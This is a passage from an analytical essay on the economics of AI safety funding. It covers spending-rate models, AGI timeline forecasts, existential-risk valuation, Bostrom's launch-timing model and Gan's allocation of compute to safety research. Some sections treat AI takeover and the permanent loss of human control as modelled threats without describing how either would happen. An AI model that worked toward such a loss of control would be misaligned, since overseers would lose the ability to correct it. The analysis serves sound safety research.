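|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.9% | 0.85 | 4.7% | 0.24 |
| 10 years | 15.8% | 1.6 | 15.8% | 1.6 |
| 20 years | 10.2% | 2.0 | 14.5% | 2.9 |

With a constant hazard, the yearly budget more than triples between the five-year and ten-year windows, whereas Jones's figures fall slightly. It hardly changes between ten and twenty years because, although the total risk doubles, people have less life left to lose and have already bought the most effective protection.

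None of these percentages is a good guide to actual spending. Matching the units in Jones's working paper reduces every budget in the table to zero.

The effect of the window can still be checked at a risk high enough to justify some spending. With matched units and a hazard of 1% a year, the best yearly budgets for windows of 5, 10 and 20 years are 16.9%, 15.8% and 10.2%. These equal Jones's published figures because matching the units divides the value of life by the length of the window, while a constant hazard multiplies the total risk by the same number, so the two changes cancel. If the total risk is instead fixed at 10%, the budgets are about 28%, 16% and 6%. After the correction, a longer window lowers the yearly budget in both cases, but much more steeply when the total risk is fixed. Between five and twenty years, total spending more than doubles with a constant hazard and falls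 slightly with a fixed total risk.

### When to spend a fixed fund

A government can raise money every year, while a foundation usually has a fixed sum and must decide how fast to spend it. If unspent money earns 5% a year, $1 million becomes $1.63 million in ten years. That pays for more research, but the research helps only if it isn't too late to matter. If a dollar buys the same amount of safety now and later, waiting ten years is worthwhile only if the chance that dangerous AI arrives first is below about 39%, because a 61% chance of putting $1.63 million to use is worth about as much as spending $1 million now.

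In most models of this choice, the danger comes when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model by Dickens in which AGI kills everyone unless safety researchers have done enough work by the time it arrives. Nobody knows how much work is enough or when AGI will arrive. Once a decade, donors decide how much of their money to spend on research, and they invest the rest. If AGI goes well, they can enjoy whatever money is left.

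With a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050, the best spending rate in this model peaks at 3% of the fund a year. If the chance reaches 50% in ten years, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% afterwards. If it takes a hundred years to reach 50%, the best rate is zero for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Dickens calls it a toy model and lists its unrealistic assumptions, including that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly.

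*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) recommends much faster spending. Its model has a single funder who controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk, estimated at $4 billion. Each year the funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers. Both have diminishing returns, and influence also becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the probability that AGI goes well rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

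They conclude that the funder should spend at least 5% of the money a year and in some cases up to 35%. The community was then spending at most 3%. These are their approximate best rates for the years to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Each date is a median, so there is a 50% chance of AGI by then. A fund that earns 10% and spends 30% each year will shrink to about 27% of its original size after five years, while one that earns the same but spends 5% will grow by about a quarter.

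Difficulty has opposite effects in the first and last columns because the curve is S-shaped. If the problem is hard and AGI is probably close, the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve. If there is plenty of time, it is better to let the money grow until it can pay for enough work to reach it. For the same reason, a poor funder should save for longer than a rich one.

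The two models differ partly in how much value they give leftover money. In Dickens's model, donors benefit from having money after AGI arrives, which is a reason not to spend too much on research. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the probability that AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value. An early version of Dickens's model also gave leftover money no value, and its optimal spending was much faster, sometimes using the entire fund. A foundation that works only on AI safety is closer to Cook and Corlouer's funder, while one that could also buy malaria nets is closer to Dickens's donors, although it wouldn't have to wait for AGI to buy them.

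Cook and Corlouer are also optimistic about the effect of spending. In their model, 10% more money raises the discounted probability of success from 31.7% to 33.2%, or about one basis point for every $2.7 million. That is near the low end of Sempere's cost range. They say that the inputs are guesses and that the model handles research funded by others poorly, which matters most when AGI is far away.

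The estimates of how much slow spending loses are more useful than the exact optimal rates. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule does about 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year if the median AGI date is 2030, but only 12% better if it is 2050. For a hard problem with a 2050 median, the difference is under 2%. A funder who spends slowly therefore loses much more if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. These comparisons don't show how much a funder would lose by spending quickly if AGI turned out to be decades away.

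Saving some money for the period just before AGI is also valuable if funders can tell when AGI is near. Cook and Corlouer call such a warning a fire alarm. If the funder learns six months before AGI that it is coming and can spend 10% of the remaining money in that time, the result is 36% better than with no alarm. The alarm also makes it optimal to spend more beforehand. But saved money can be lost. The paper appeared in October 2022 and named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role, and the company behind the foundation went bankrupt the following month.

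The models can also produce strange results when applied to labour. In reply to a commenter, Dickens tried an example in which the field has 1% of the researchers it needs, recruitment and training increase the number by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan in the model was to only recruit and train until 2050, even though AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. A real field that did no research for that long would probably have nobody able to teach the recruits.

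### When AGI might arrive

The best rate depends heavily on the arrival date, and forecasts of that date vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed them for RAND, a US research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power mostly gave dates in the 2030s. Forecasts that depend on AI passing set tests, like those on the forecasting site Metaculus, had moved from about fifty years away to about five years after 2025. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

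Some of this spread comes from definitions. The same researchers gave 2116 as the median date for the full automation of labour, 69 years after their median date for machines that outperform people at every task, although such machines could presumably do people's jobs. Rewording a single definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. But Sarma and colleagues also found large disagreements among people with similar training in the same organisation who looked at the same data.

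The forecasts also change quickly. The survey's median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey the year before. A funder who had built a twenty-year schedule around the previous median would have needed a new schedule a year later.

Cook and Corlouer wrote in 2022, when median dates of 2030 and 2050 were eight and 28 years away; the equivalent dates in late 2026 are 2034 and 2054. A foundation with $1 billion that expects AGI by 2034 and thinks the problem is of medium difficulty would spend roughly $300 million in the first year, while one that accepts the survey's 2047 would spend a little over $100 million. Both rates are well above the 3% that the community was spending in 2022. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than single dates to optimise around. A fund could follow this advice by choosing a spending rate that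 does tolerably well for both dates and changing it when the evidence changes.

### Short timelines are not always the best target

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the case for concentrating on the worlds where AGI comes soon when a funder is unsure of the date. The argument for doing so is that the danger is greater in those worlds and fewer people are working on it. The paper compares how much good a funder or researcher could do if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045.

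For work against an AI takeover, the answer is the reduction in the risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. The second factor is easy to forget. A world that avoids a takeover in 2027 could still end up under the control of a few people, because AI would have improved so quickly that institutions had no time to respond. By 2045 China is more likely to lead in AI, which the note also treats as lowering the value of the future, since it expects a greater concentration of power there. Two of the researchers estimated the chance of avoiding these and other failures:

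| Automation of AI research | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The probabilities behind the first researcher's 2045 figure multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 still scores higher. On these numbers, work aimed at 2027 has to remove about 30% to 50% more risk than work aimed at 2035 to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately might manage this. Funders probably can't, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. With more time, funders could start organisations, train people, and perhaps pay for large numbers of human-controlled AI researchers. Forethought therefore suggests that funders concentrate on scenarios close to 2035.

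The funder also has to account for how likely each date is, which this comparison leaves out. Suppose a grant would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points if the date is 2027 and by 1 point if it is 2035, and the funder gives these dates probabilities of 20% and 40%. With the first researcher's values, the 2027 scenario contributes 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.21 = 0.063 and the 2035 scenario contributes 0.4 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.108. The 2035 scenario contributes more even though the grant removes less risk there. If the probabilities were swapped, the 2027 scenario would contribute more than twice as much as the 2035 scenario (0.126 compared with 0.054).

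The two researchers' estimates of how good the future is likely to be differ by a factor of about four, and they write that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. Their figures are much too weak to support a choice of year. The argument about funders rests instead on how fast a field can absorb money, which funders know something about from experience.

### People who have not been born

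Extending the evaluation horizon beyond the lives of people now alive could matter more than any of these choices, especially if the harm could cause extinction. It may make little difference in the running example, because 99% of humanity survives and the population could recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99%, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

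Jones extends his analysis to only one future generation, the same size as the present one. He values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because a newborn has more years ahead. This at least triples the value of avoiding extinction and nearly doubles his baseline budget.

If the analyst discounts at 3%, counting every later generation adds only 44% to the total for people alive today. A constant population of 8.2 billion lives 8.2 billion life-years every year. Discounted at 3% forever, this comes to 8.2 billion / 0.03 = 273 billion life-years, compared with 190 billion for the people alive today. To get a much larger number, the analyst has to give future lives nearly the same weight as present ones. Many philosophers think this is right and would discount the future only for the chance that nobody will be alive then.

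That chance turns out to limit the value of the future as well, as the philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value v and ends in extinction with the same probability r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth four centuries if the risk r is 20% per century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving the risk in later centuries unchanged, gains f × v, where v is the value of one century. The gain doesn't depend on r, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future being saved, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth no more than one extra century.

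The value of a single century is still large. If a $1 billion programme removed a thousandth of this century's extinction risk, it would save 820 million life-years in expectation, at about $1.22 each, because a century at today's population contains 820 billion life-years. If only people now alive counted, the cost would be about $15 per life-year at an extinction risk of 20% and $305 at 1%. Including future generations therefore lowers the cost per life-year by a factor of 12 at 20% risk and 250 at 1%. Thorstad's argument works against its target, the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes, but it doesn't show that the spending would be poor value.

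Reducing this century's risk is worth more if later centuries are better or more populous. If value grows by the same amount each century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century at a risk of 20%, and fifty centuries at a risk of 0.2%. A lasting reduction adds little when risk is high. If every century has equal value and a 20% risk, cutting the risk of every future century by 10% is worth only five ninths of a century, because each century remains nearly as dangerous as before. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends this model to risks that change over time and reductions that last for different periods.

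The gain becomes very large only if the risk is high now but soon falls and stays low. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and that surviving it leads to a safe future worth S. Apart from a small term, the value of cutting this century's risk is

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

These are Thorstad's results for a 10% cut when the present risk is 20% per century, in centuries of human life:

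| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so making the first century safer achieves little.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, but unity may not reduce the risk enough. India and China each have more than 15% of the world's population, so joining a united world would make either country care about less than seven times as many people as it does now, and the required fall in risk may be far larger. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a better argument that the risk will fall. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they should move workers and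 research into safety until the risk is close to zero. Thorstad replies that the model attributes the danger to consumption, while the worst risks probably come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. And countries may not spend the best amount on safety when each would prefer the others to pay.

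Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. A safe and very capable AI might help people prevent every later catastrophe. This century's danger would then be the last, and the table would understate the value of surviving it. Jones similarly assumes that the danger ends for good after one period. But an AI powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and it isn't obvious that such a world would be safe for thousands of years.

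Another reply is that even a constant risk could be very low. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, starts from the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity about 1,000 more years on average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this risk is at least ten times too high, and a tenth of it would give 10,000 years. Someone who finds both estimates equally believable should expect 5,500 years, whereas averaging the two risks first would give only about 1,800.

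The same arithmetic applies to the chance that the danger will end. If a funder gives a 1% probability to the best case in the table, worth 160 centuries, and 99% to the worst, worth a tenth of a century, the average is 1.7 centuries, or 17 times the value in the worst case. Nearly all of that average comes from the 1% probability, for which there is even less evidence than for p.

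## Counting slower AI progress as a cost of safety

Every cost so far has been a sum of money. A safety programme can also require a developer to release a system later, or to give safety researchers chips that would otherwise have served customers or trained a stronger model. Either way, people get some of the benefits of AI later, and an analyst who counts only the money will underestimate the programme's cost.

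At p = 1%, a catastrophe that kills 82 million people means 820,000 expected deaths, and the $1 billion programme averts 820 of them. Suppose that AI-assisted medicine is about to start preventing 100,000 deaths a year, and that the programme delays it. Each day of delay would lead to about 270 deaths, so three days would cancel the whole benefit. A safety test that runs alongside development and does not delay it would cause none of these deaths. The analyst therefore needs to know how long a programme delays AI and what people lose in the meantime.

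### Faster growth or longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simplest form of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones says he made up.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. One more year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption and gains 10%, so it is worth the risk. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption does. They should stop using the AI when

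value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

With these numbers, the right side is 10. How soon people get there depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value (Growiec and Prettner call it θ):

| γ | Best number of years | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
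| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year costs 12% of consumption but still gains 10%, so the best number of years is zero in every row.

The results are cautious when γ is 2 or 3 because utility has an upper limit, as it did for Growiec and Prettner's planner. Under Jones's assumptions with γ at 2, a person's yearly utility is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption, so even infinite wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. With γ at 3, the maximum risk is about 8%.

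Longer lives can justify more risk than higher consumption can. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and left consumption unchanged, total utility would double too, and the same person would break even at a 50% risk of dying immediately. Jones describes gains in life expectancy as "in the same units" as the risk, because a catastrophe takes away years of life and better medicine adds them. The gain therefore doesn't shrink as people get richer. He concludes that large falls in mortality could make large extinction risks bearable, even for someone very cautious about trading lives for consumption.

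The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption. They would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, compared with up to 1.7% for the average American.

In Jones's model, stopping is permanent and nobody uses the time to make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow safety progress during a pause. The original code had an error, and a correction from August 2025 reports that a pause is the best choice for some parameter values.

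### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people who already exist matter. His analysis centres on longer lives. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die eventually and about 170,000 people die every day.

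The first step compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, an average person has 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

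(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60 = 33%.

Launching later may be safer, so the second step adds progress in safety research. Suppose the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, with r as the continuous rate of decline. People die at a rate m0 = 1/40 a year while they wait and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

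(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. With the risk at that level, another year of research would lower it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting would lose about as many lives as it saved.

The best delay is longest when safety work reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting achieves so little. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year, because the work is soon done.

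Bostrom then adds three more assumptions, one at a time. The first is a discount rate of 3%, which shrinks the 1,400 years to about 33 and the 40 years to 18. The second is that a year of life after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now. The third is that extra QALYs lose value as people get more of them. He raises the discounted total to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies of how people compare longer and shorter lives. This table, recalculated from the formulas in his appendices, assumes that the risk falls by 10% a year:

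| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 97% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% added | 44% | 2.6 | 11.3 | 15.8 |
| Life twice as good added | 72% | 0 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Diminishing value of QALYs added | 61% | 1.1 | 8.4 | 12.6 |

If the risk starts at 5%, the best delay is zero in every row. Discounting makes waiting more attractive because most of the extra years are far away, while a better life after the launch makes it less attractive. None of the changes makes the launch close to safe. In the last row, with a starting risk of 50% or 80%, the launch goes ahead with about a 21% chance that it kills everyone.

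The constant death rate makes the model overstate how many people would die during a delay. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths a year, but 170,000 people die each day, which comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a delay of a few years than the model implies. If the rate stayed at 0.76% throughout the wait, the first row's launch point would fall from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best delay starting from a 50% risk would rise from 9 years to 20. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the correct delay is probably between 9 and 20 years.

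### When a pause would do the most good

The simple model treats every year of safety work alike. In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before a developer can build the system from any pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. Progress would slow after perhaps a year, once they had solved the easier problems.

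In this version, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of the scenarios, it is also best to speed up earlier development so that the pause starts sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it as the work proceeds. The developer starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. A system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing each test, so a dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This does better than any launch date fixed in advance, but only if the developer is willing to act on a failed test.

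Advances in ordinary medicine could also justify a longer pause. If people expected the rate at which ageing harms them to fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten years. If weaker AI systems led to new weapons that made the world more dangerous, that would be a reason to shorten the pause.

### What the calculation leaves out

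The main limit of the analysis, which Bostrom acknowledges, is that it counts only people who already exist. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also writes that a pause could backfire in practice by coming too early and using up public patience, driving development into secret or military projects, or becoming permanent.

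The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that many people care about future generations, and that a calculation omitting them is a poor guide to what those people want. Even a little of this concern changes the answer a lot. Suppose people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the calculation otherwise counts only life expectancy, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay would grow from 9 years to almost 20, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%.

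Bostrom has replied to such criticism that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of a reasonable moral view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. His earlier papers did this for the opposite position, which concentrates on future generations. He also points out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. But a government can give future people little weight and still care whether there are any.

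Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey tactic", making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Häggström fears policymakers will remember only the bold claim. Bostrom's disclaimers are clear, but the slogans and the surgery comparison are easier to quote than an assumption about whose interests count.

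A surgeon also needs the patient's consent. Häggström thinks requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's people. He doubts they would get it, since he expects most people to reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 in return for the chance to live to 1,000. The power of 0.74 doesn't capture this reluctance, because it comes from questions about a person's own lifespan, not about risking everyone's.

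Other objections concern who would benefit. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay. But his model gives everyone the longer life. If only a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and the rest still got 40, the average would be 176 years, and under the simple comparison a launch would be worthwhile at a risk of up to 77%, even though nine people in ten would gain nothing from it. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of people killed. On that reading, a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would also be worthwhile, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

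Some critics add that superintelligence isn't the only possible route to longer lives. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but notes that it has been slow so far.

The calculation is still useful to a funder who accepts much of this criticism. If a successful launch would give people 1,400 years, then a catastrophe that prevents it takes 1,400 years from each victim rather than 40. At p = 1%, this would cut the cost of the $1 billion programme from $30,500 to about $870 per life-year, provided the programme delayed nothing. A delay of about seven minutes would cancel the benefit, because some 820 people die worldwide in that time, as many as the programme is expected to save. Large benefits from AI therefore strengthen the case for safety work that doesn't slow development and weaken the case for work that does.

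### Paying for safety with computing power

In Bostrom's model, the only way to buy more safety is to wait. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a paper dated November 2026, looks at a developer that can also move computing power into safety research. The developer divides its chips between three uses. At what Gan calls full speed, 50% go to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate programming and ends when it is better than the top human experts. (Anthropic's Claude helped with the algebra, the code and the editing, and Gan checked the output.)

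The catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Each month that a system of a given capability is in use adds some danger, and so does each step to a stronger system. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers all later danger by the same proportion. Returns diminish, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan measures the cost in services that customers lose. The value of those services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them. Reducing the customers' share of computing power from 45% to 35.2% raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8% and loses 1 − √(35.2/45) = 11.5% of the services' value. This loss is the budget in the main results, and it equals about two months of average service over the 18 months. If the shares stay constant, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

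Spending the same budget early lowers the probability to 51%. Safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less at the start, when the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. This plan does not delay advances in capability, so its only cost is poorer service for customers during takeoff.

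The developer could instead take the chips from capability research. At the constant allocation, this removes about 25% more danger per chip than taking them from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. If safety research is very unproductive, taking chips from customers removes more danger, because slower progress also means more months of exposure. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days, so customers wait that much longer for the best models and for any chips that capability research no longer needs.

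Which source is cheaper depends mainly on how many of those chips customers could use afterwards. If they could use all of them, their share would rise to 95%, and delay would be expensive enough to make customers the cheaper source. If the chips were unsuitable for serving customers, the share would stay at 45%, delay would cost little, and capability research would be cheaper. The two sources would cost the same at a share of 63.5%.

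Other assumptions can move that figure past either end of the range:

- If capability research already uses more than about 64% of the chips, it is the cheaper source whatever customers can use, because losing a few chips hardly slows it. Anthropic's accounts put at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 outside paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could still be below 64%.
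- If the safety budget is above about 30% of customer services, capability research is again cheaper, because customers have so little left that each further cut hurts them more.
- If the value of customer services rises almost in proportion to computing power, customers are the cheaper source even when they could not use the extra chips later.

For the main budget, the source makes little difference. The best plan that also cuts capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.9 percentage points more than the plan in which only customers pay.

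The 75% is an assumption. Gan takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the results as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate. Starting from 25%, the same budget lowers the probability to 14%. In both cases it removes about 49% of the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the takeoff period. The $1 billion programme, by comparison, lowers p by only a thousandth of its value, for example from 1% to 0.999%. The 49% is so high largely because Gan assumes safety research is productive enough that a one-year pause at the start would reduce the probability from 75% to 40%, removing 63% of the hazard. If safety research achieves much less than Gan assumes, the same chips would bring a much smaller benefit.

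The model also includes only one developer and represents its rivals by capping any delay at 12 months. In the main case, it assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. The model works well for comparing sources of computing power, because the break-even share is 63.5% whether the starting risk is 75%, 25% or 5%. To decide whether to buy the safety at all, a funder would also need a price for the lost services and a separate estimate of the risk.

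Suppose customers would have valued the services of the takeoff period at $100 billion (an invented figure), so that the budget costs them $11.5 billion. If the risk at full speed is 75%, the plan removes about 2,400 basis points of it, at $4.8 million each. If the risk is 25%, each basis point costs about $10 million. If it is 1%, and the plan removes the same proportion of the hazard, each costs around $240 million.

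## Dividing a budget between frequent and rare AI harms

A funder who has priced several programmes must still divide the budget between them, and some may target AI harms that happen every week while others target harms that may never happen. The standard approach, which economists call the equal-marginal rule, is to move money between programmes until the last dollar in each averts the same expected harm. Until then, moving a dollar from a programme where it averts less expected harm to one where it averts more reduces the total without increasing the budget.

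Suppose that bad medical advice from chatbots kills 1,000 people a year, and that hospitals can count the deaths. Programme A spends $10 million to cut these deaths by 5% for one year. It averts 50 deaths, or 2,000 DALYs at 40 life-years per death, so averting each DALY costs $5,000. The $1 billion catastrophe programme costs $305/p per DALY, which equals $5,000 when p is about 6%. On these figures, a funder should start with A unless they think p is higher than that.

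The funder could check within a few years whether A was working, but will probably never know whether the catastrophe programme was. The equal-marginal rule does not account for this difference, because an expected DALY counts the same whether the evidence for it is a hospital record or a guess about p. Being able to check is still useful, because the funder can stop paying for a programme that fails.

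### Why the answer is usually a mix

Even if A's cost per DALY stayed at $5,000, preventing all 1,000 deaths would take only $200 million, because they come to 40,000 DALYs a year. A's lower cost per DALY is therefore not enough reason to give it the whole $1 billion.

In practice the returns would fall much sooner. Suppose that each further $10 million cuts the remaining deaths by 5%. Averting the first DALY costs about $4,900, and the cost of averting one more doubles with every $135 million spent. The catastrophe programme removes only a thousandth of p, so assume for now that its cost per DALY is constant and that the funder can buy any fraction of it. At p = 1% that cost is $30,500. The funder should spend about $360 million on A, at which point averting one more DALY through A also costs $30,500, and put the other $640 million into the catastrophe programme.

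| Division of $1 billion at p = 1% | DALYs averted |
|---|---|
| Everything to the catastrophe programme | 32,800 |
| In proportion to expected harm ($12 million to A) | 34,800 |
| Everything to A | 39,800 |
| Equal last dollars ($360 million to A) | 54,700 |

The second row follows advice given to real organisations. According to Saeri and colleagues, the ISO 31000 standard for risk management recommends effort in proportion to expected harm. At p = 1%, the catastrophe causes 82,000 expected deaths a year and the chatbots cause 1,000, so the catastrophe programme gets almost 99% of the money. This split is poor because the size of a harm doesn't show how much of it a dollar can remove. Expert rankings of AI risks by severity have the same limitation when a funder uses them to divide a budget.

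The best division changes a lot with p. It also changes if the catastrophe programme has diminishing returns of its own, as it probably would once the funder had paid for the most promising research. The last column assumes that its cost per DALY starts at $305/p and doubles with every $500 million:

| p | Best amount for A, catastrophe programme at constant cost | Best amount for A, catastrophe programme at rising cost |
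|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $810 million | $850 million |
| 1% | $360 million | $490 million |
| 10% | $0 | $140 million |

With rising costs, both programmes get some money at all three values of p, so people who disagree about p would disagree only about each programme's share of the budget.

Little is known about how quickly the returns to safety work fall. In Gan's model, giving up 11.5% of the value of customer services lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but giving up 34.5% lowers it only to 36%, and giving up 69.1% only to 30%. Each percentage point of value given up therefore lowers the probability by an average of about 2 percentage points over the first 11.5%, but by less than 0.2 between 34.5% and 69.1%. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, a developer could exhaust the most cost-effective improvements well before giving up most of the value of its customer services.

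A small funder may still be right to put everything into one programme. At p = 1% and a constant cost for the catastrophe programme, a funder with $300 million should give it all to A, because even the last dollar would avert more expected DALYs there. The calculation has to include other funders' spending. If governments already put $500 million a year into A, averting another DALY through A costs more than $60,000, and the same funder should give everything to the catastrophe programme.

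### Large projects change each other's value

The equal-marginal rule is simple to apply when the programmes are small compared with the economy. For very large projects, the value of each one depends on which others go ahead. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that preventing each of several catastrophes can be worth the cost when considered alone, even if society should not prevent them all.

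Their simplest case has two catastrophes that will certainly happen at some later date unless people pay to avert them. Each would halve consumption at that date. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and later. Consumption starts at 1, and total welfare is −1/(consumption today) − 1/(consumption later), so a number closer to zero is better:

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
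|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other, even though averting either one is worth the cost when considered separately. If people take one catastrophe as given, they would sacrifice up to 40% of consumption to avert the other, which is more than the 35% it costs.

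This happens partly because paying for the first project makes people poorer, so a second sacrifice hurts more. The first project also makes the future richer than it would have been, so another halving of consumption does less damage. People would give up at most 60% of consumption to avert both catastrophes, well short of twice 40%. Once they have averted one, averting the other is worth only a third of what they have left, and it costs 35%.

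Martin and Pindyck's full model, in which catastrophes arrive at random and can happen repeatedly, gives a test for a second project when the first is going ahead anyway:

B2 / K2 > 1 + B1

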